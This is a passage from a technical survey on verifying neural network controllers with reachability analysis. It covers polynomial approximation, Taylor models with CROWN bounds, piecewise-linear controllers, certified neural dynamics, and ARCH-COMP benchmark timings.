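Fitting a simple formula to a network's outputs and adding an interval for the error is also an older idea. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, fit a polynomial by regression and then prove its error interval in two parts:

1. They approximate the polynomial by linear pieces, to within a chosen tolerance.
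2. They use mixed-integer linear programming, together with a gradient search, to bound the difference between the network and those pieces.

The error interval is the sum of the two errors. The reachability tool Flow* then combines the polynomial with the plant's equations. It represents states by *Taylor models* (polynomials plus an interval), so it can track which command belongs to which state.

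Dutta and colleagues analyse sampled control. In one example, the cart with the swinging arm, a network of 300 neurons updates the command once per second. The analysis failed after two control periods when they used only the network's output range, but with polynomials it produced a tight enclosure for 20 periods. Their starting box was only 0.01 wide in each coordinate. In the 2026 competition, three tools verified a version with a starting box ten times as wide, also for 20 seconds, and the fastest took under three seconds.

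A polynomial can approximate a kink more closely than a line. On the region from 0.5 to 1.5 in the running example, the best quadratic is x² − 2.5x + 0.531, with an error band of ±0.031, a quarter as wide as the best line's. However, the polynomial makes the closed loop nonlinear even if the plant is linear, so the exact formula for linear systems no longer applies.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, also hold the command constant between updates, but they approximate the network with Bernstein polynomials built from its values on a regular grid. The method works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including networks that mix several activation functions. They report accuracy comparable to or better than that of earlier tools, but longer computing times.

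Bernstein polynomials converge slowly at a kink. In the running example, the largest error is 0.125 with degree 2, 0.094 with degree 4 and 0.049 with degree 16. The grid also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 12 inputs, a polynomial of degree 2 in each input requires evaluating the network at 3¹², or 531,441, points.

ReachNN's practical error bound relies on sampling, but the Lipschitz constant makes the bound rigorous by limiting how much the error can change between samples. The same idea could turn the sampled bands of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues into proven ones. In the running example, the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the linear piece has a slope of −0.5, so their difference changes by at most 1.5 times the distance between two states. With samples 0.01 apart, no state is more than 0.005 from a sample, so widening the band by 0.0075 is enough. The taxiing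 network has four inputs, so a grid of 100 points per input would take 100 million evaluations for each linear piece. The network's Lipschitz constant could also be too large for the bound to be useful.

Polynomial methods could in principle handle continuous actuation too, with the same containment check that linear pieces need.

### Taylor models with linear bounds

Some newer tools use Taylor models for the plant and CROWN for the network. At each control update, the Taylor model describes the current states as a polynomial in a few variables, plus an interval. CROWN computes linear bounds on the network over these states. Substituting the Taylor model into the bounds expresses the command in the same variables as the state, which preserves most of the dependency between state and command. The tool then holds the command constant and computes the plant's motion until the next update.

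CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, works this way. It verified a double pendulum with four state variables in 67 seconds, after splitting the starting set into 225 parts. JuliaReach, another competitor, took 825 seconds on the same problem, and CORA could not decide it. CORA was faster than CROWN-Reach on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes, for both the network and the plant.

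*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes DiffReach, a Taylor model method for graphics processors. A full quadratic Taylor model for n state variables needs about n³ coefficients. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, their products with time, so it needs about n². This loses some accuracy on strongly curved sets, but the paper reports experiments with up to 72 dimensions. DiffReach can also calculate how the reachable set changes with the network's weights, so training can favour controllers with small reachable sets.

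The paper calls immrax's interval propagation conservative. This criticism is fair for boxes, which lose the relations between coordinates that Taylor models keep, but less so for immrax's newer polytope method. DiffReach and immrax also solve different problems, because DiffReach holds the command constant between updates and immrax does not.

### Controllers trained as linear pieces

An engineer who can still choose the controller can avoid the approximation error. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), divide the state space into cells and train a network that outputs the coefficients of a linear formula for each cell. The network's only input is the cell containing the state, so its coefficients are the same throughout the cell. After training, the engineer can extract one exact formula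 per cell and discard the network.

Their tool, LinCon, passes these formulas to Flow*. Control is sampled, so the formula can change only once per step, which avoids the rapid switching at cell borders that continuous actuation could cause.

LinCon's largest speed-up, a factor of 438, was on a system with three state variables. LinCon took 3.3 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds to verify a conventional network with four layers of 200 neurons for the same task. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, LinCon computed 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. Two tools for conventional networks completed only two steps within the two-hour limit.

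However, these comparisons use different controllers, and some of LinCon's are very simple. For the quadrotor, training succeeded with a single cell, so the final controller is one linear formula for the whole state space. This shows that reinforcement learning can find a good linear controller for this task, but it is not evidence that LinCon can handle a complicated controller. The harder test was balancing a pole on a cart, which needed 16 cells and took 151 seconds to verify.

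Conventional networks have also become easier to verify since then. CORA's 33-second result in 2026 covered 50 control updates of a similar quadrotor with a conventional network of three layers of 64 neurons.

LinCon cannot verify an existing controller because it has to train its own. It would also be hard to apply to the taxiing aircraft's camera images, since dividing 128 pixel values into just two intervals each would give 2¹²⁸ cells. When retraining is possible and the state has few variables, LinCon has a clear advantage over fitted linear pieces because it has no error band.

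### Networks that approximate the dynamics

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, replace in the opposite direction. They start with a complicated system x' = f(x) and train a ReLU network N to imitate f. If the error is at most ε everywhere in the region of interest, the system

x' = N(x) + d,  with every entry of d between −ε and ε,

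has all the original trajectories among its solutions, as long as they stay in the region. This is the same argument that justifies the error band of a linear piece. The model has no separate controller, so the question of sampled or continuous control does not arise.

To prove the error bound, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into boxes and replace f in each box with a linear formula and a bounded remainder. A network verifier then checks that N stays close to the formula. If the check fails only because the remainder is too large, they split the box and try again.

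This check is almost the same as the query ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues needed for their error bands. Mathiesen and colleagues chose the verifier Marabou because it directly supports linear relations between a network's inputs and outputs, so they did not need a skip connection.

The new method certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for ten systems with up to seven state variables. The seven-variable system, a spacecraft with a low-thrust engine, took 95 seconds. An earlier method based on the solver dReal timed out after an hour on eight of the ten systems. On one of the other two, a water tank, the earlier method took 459 seconds and the new one took 0.56.

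Larger networks took much longer. Mathiesen and colleagues also certified that a network with about 67,000 parameters stays within 0.6 of one with 4.2 million parameters. This took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, although the system had only three state variables.

In principle, f could be a whole closed loop with a neural controller, because the method needs only linear bounds on f, and CROWN can provide these for a network. But the result would be a ReLU network with an error term, and an analyst would still have to compute its reachable sets. A single ε for all coordinates would also add error to equations that need no approximation, such as "the rate of change of position is velocity". Mathiesen and colleagues note that ε could vary between coordinates and regions, which would reduce this error. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid it by replacing only the controller.

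### What current tools can verify

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests these ideas on common problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results from five tools on 12 benchmarks. Four of the tools returned in 2026 and reached essentially the same verdicts on the same benchmarks. In both years, the benchmarks sampled the controller's input, and only immrax analysed continuous actuation instead.

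The table lists the 2026 times, in seconds, on some of the benchmarks for the three tools that analyse sampled control. The number of updates is the length of the analysis divided by the control period.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control updates | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with swinging arm (ReLU) | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
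| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Robot navigation (standard controller) | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 227 (smaller starting set) | undecided | no result |

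The pole on a cart has only four state variables, but its controller updates every 0.02 seconds over a ten-second analysis. That is 500 updates, ten times as many as in any other benchmark. Only CORA verified it, and only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its width in each coordinate, or about 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the analyses more conservative. Their suggestion concerns a problem without images or a grid, and it independently supports the observation that motivated the 2024 paper.

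The docking benchmark is hard because its safety rule limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, which makes the boundary of the safe set curved.

How a network is trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. In the navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single states. immrax verified the second controller under continuous actuation in 33 seconds, after dividing the starting set into 225 parts.

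The single pendulum shows that whether a network meets its specification can depend on the control model. The pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. All three tools in the table verified this for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The same network fails when it acts continuously, because a simulated run from a corner of the starting set is still outside the range at 0.5 seconds.

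Less frequent control can do better, even in the loop x' = −x. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the held command is slightly too strong, so a state that starts at 1 reaches 0.349 after one second, instead of 0.368 under continuous control. Only the sampled controller would meet a requirement to get below 0.36 within a second. A counterexample for the continuous loop therefore does not prove that the digital controller is unsafe.

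The competition reports also list a difference on a benchmark for controlling a rigid body's orientation. This case is less clear because the 2026 results table lists a violation for immrax, while the accompanying text reports a successful verification.

The competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The taxiing aircraft's joined network is much larger, but the aircraft has only two state variables. The grid used by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues would not extend to the quadrotor, whose 12 state variables would require about 2 × 10²⁵ cells at 128 per axis. The competition tools avoid such a grid by following one starting set for a limited time, at most 40 seconds in these benchmarks, so unlike the taxiing analysis, they give no guarantee for unlimited time.
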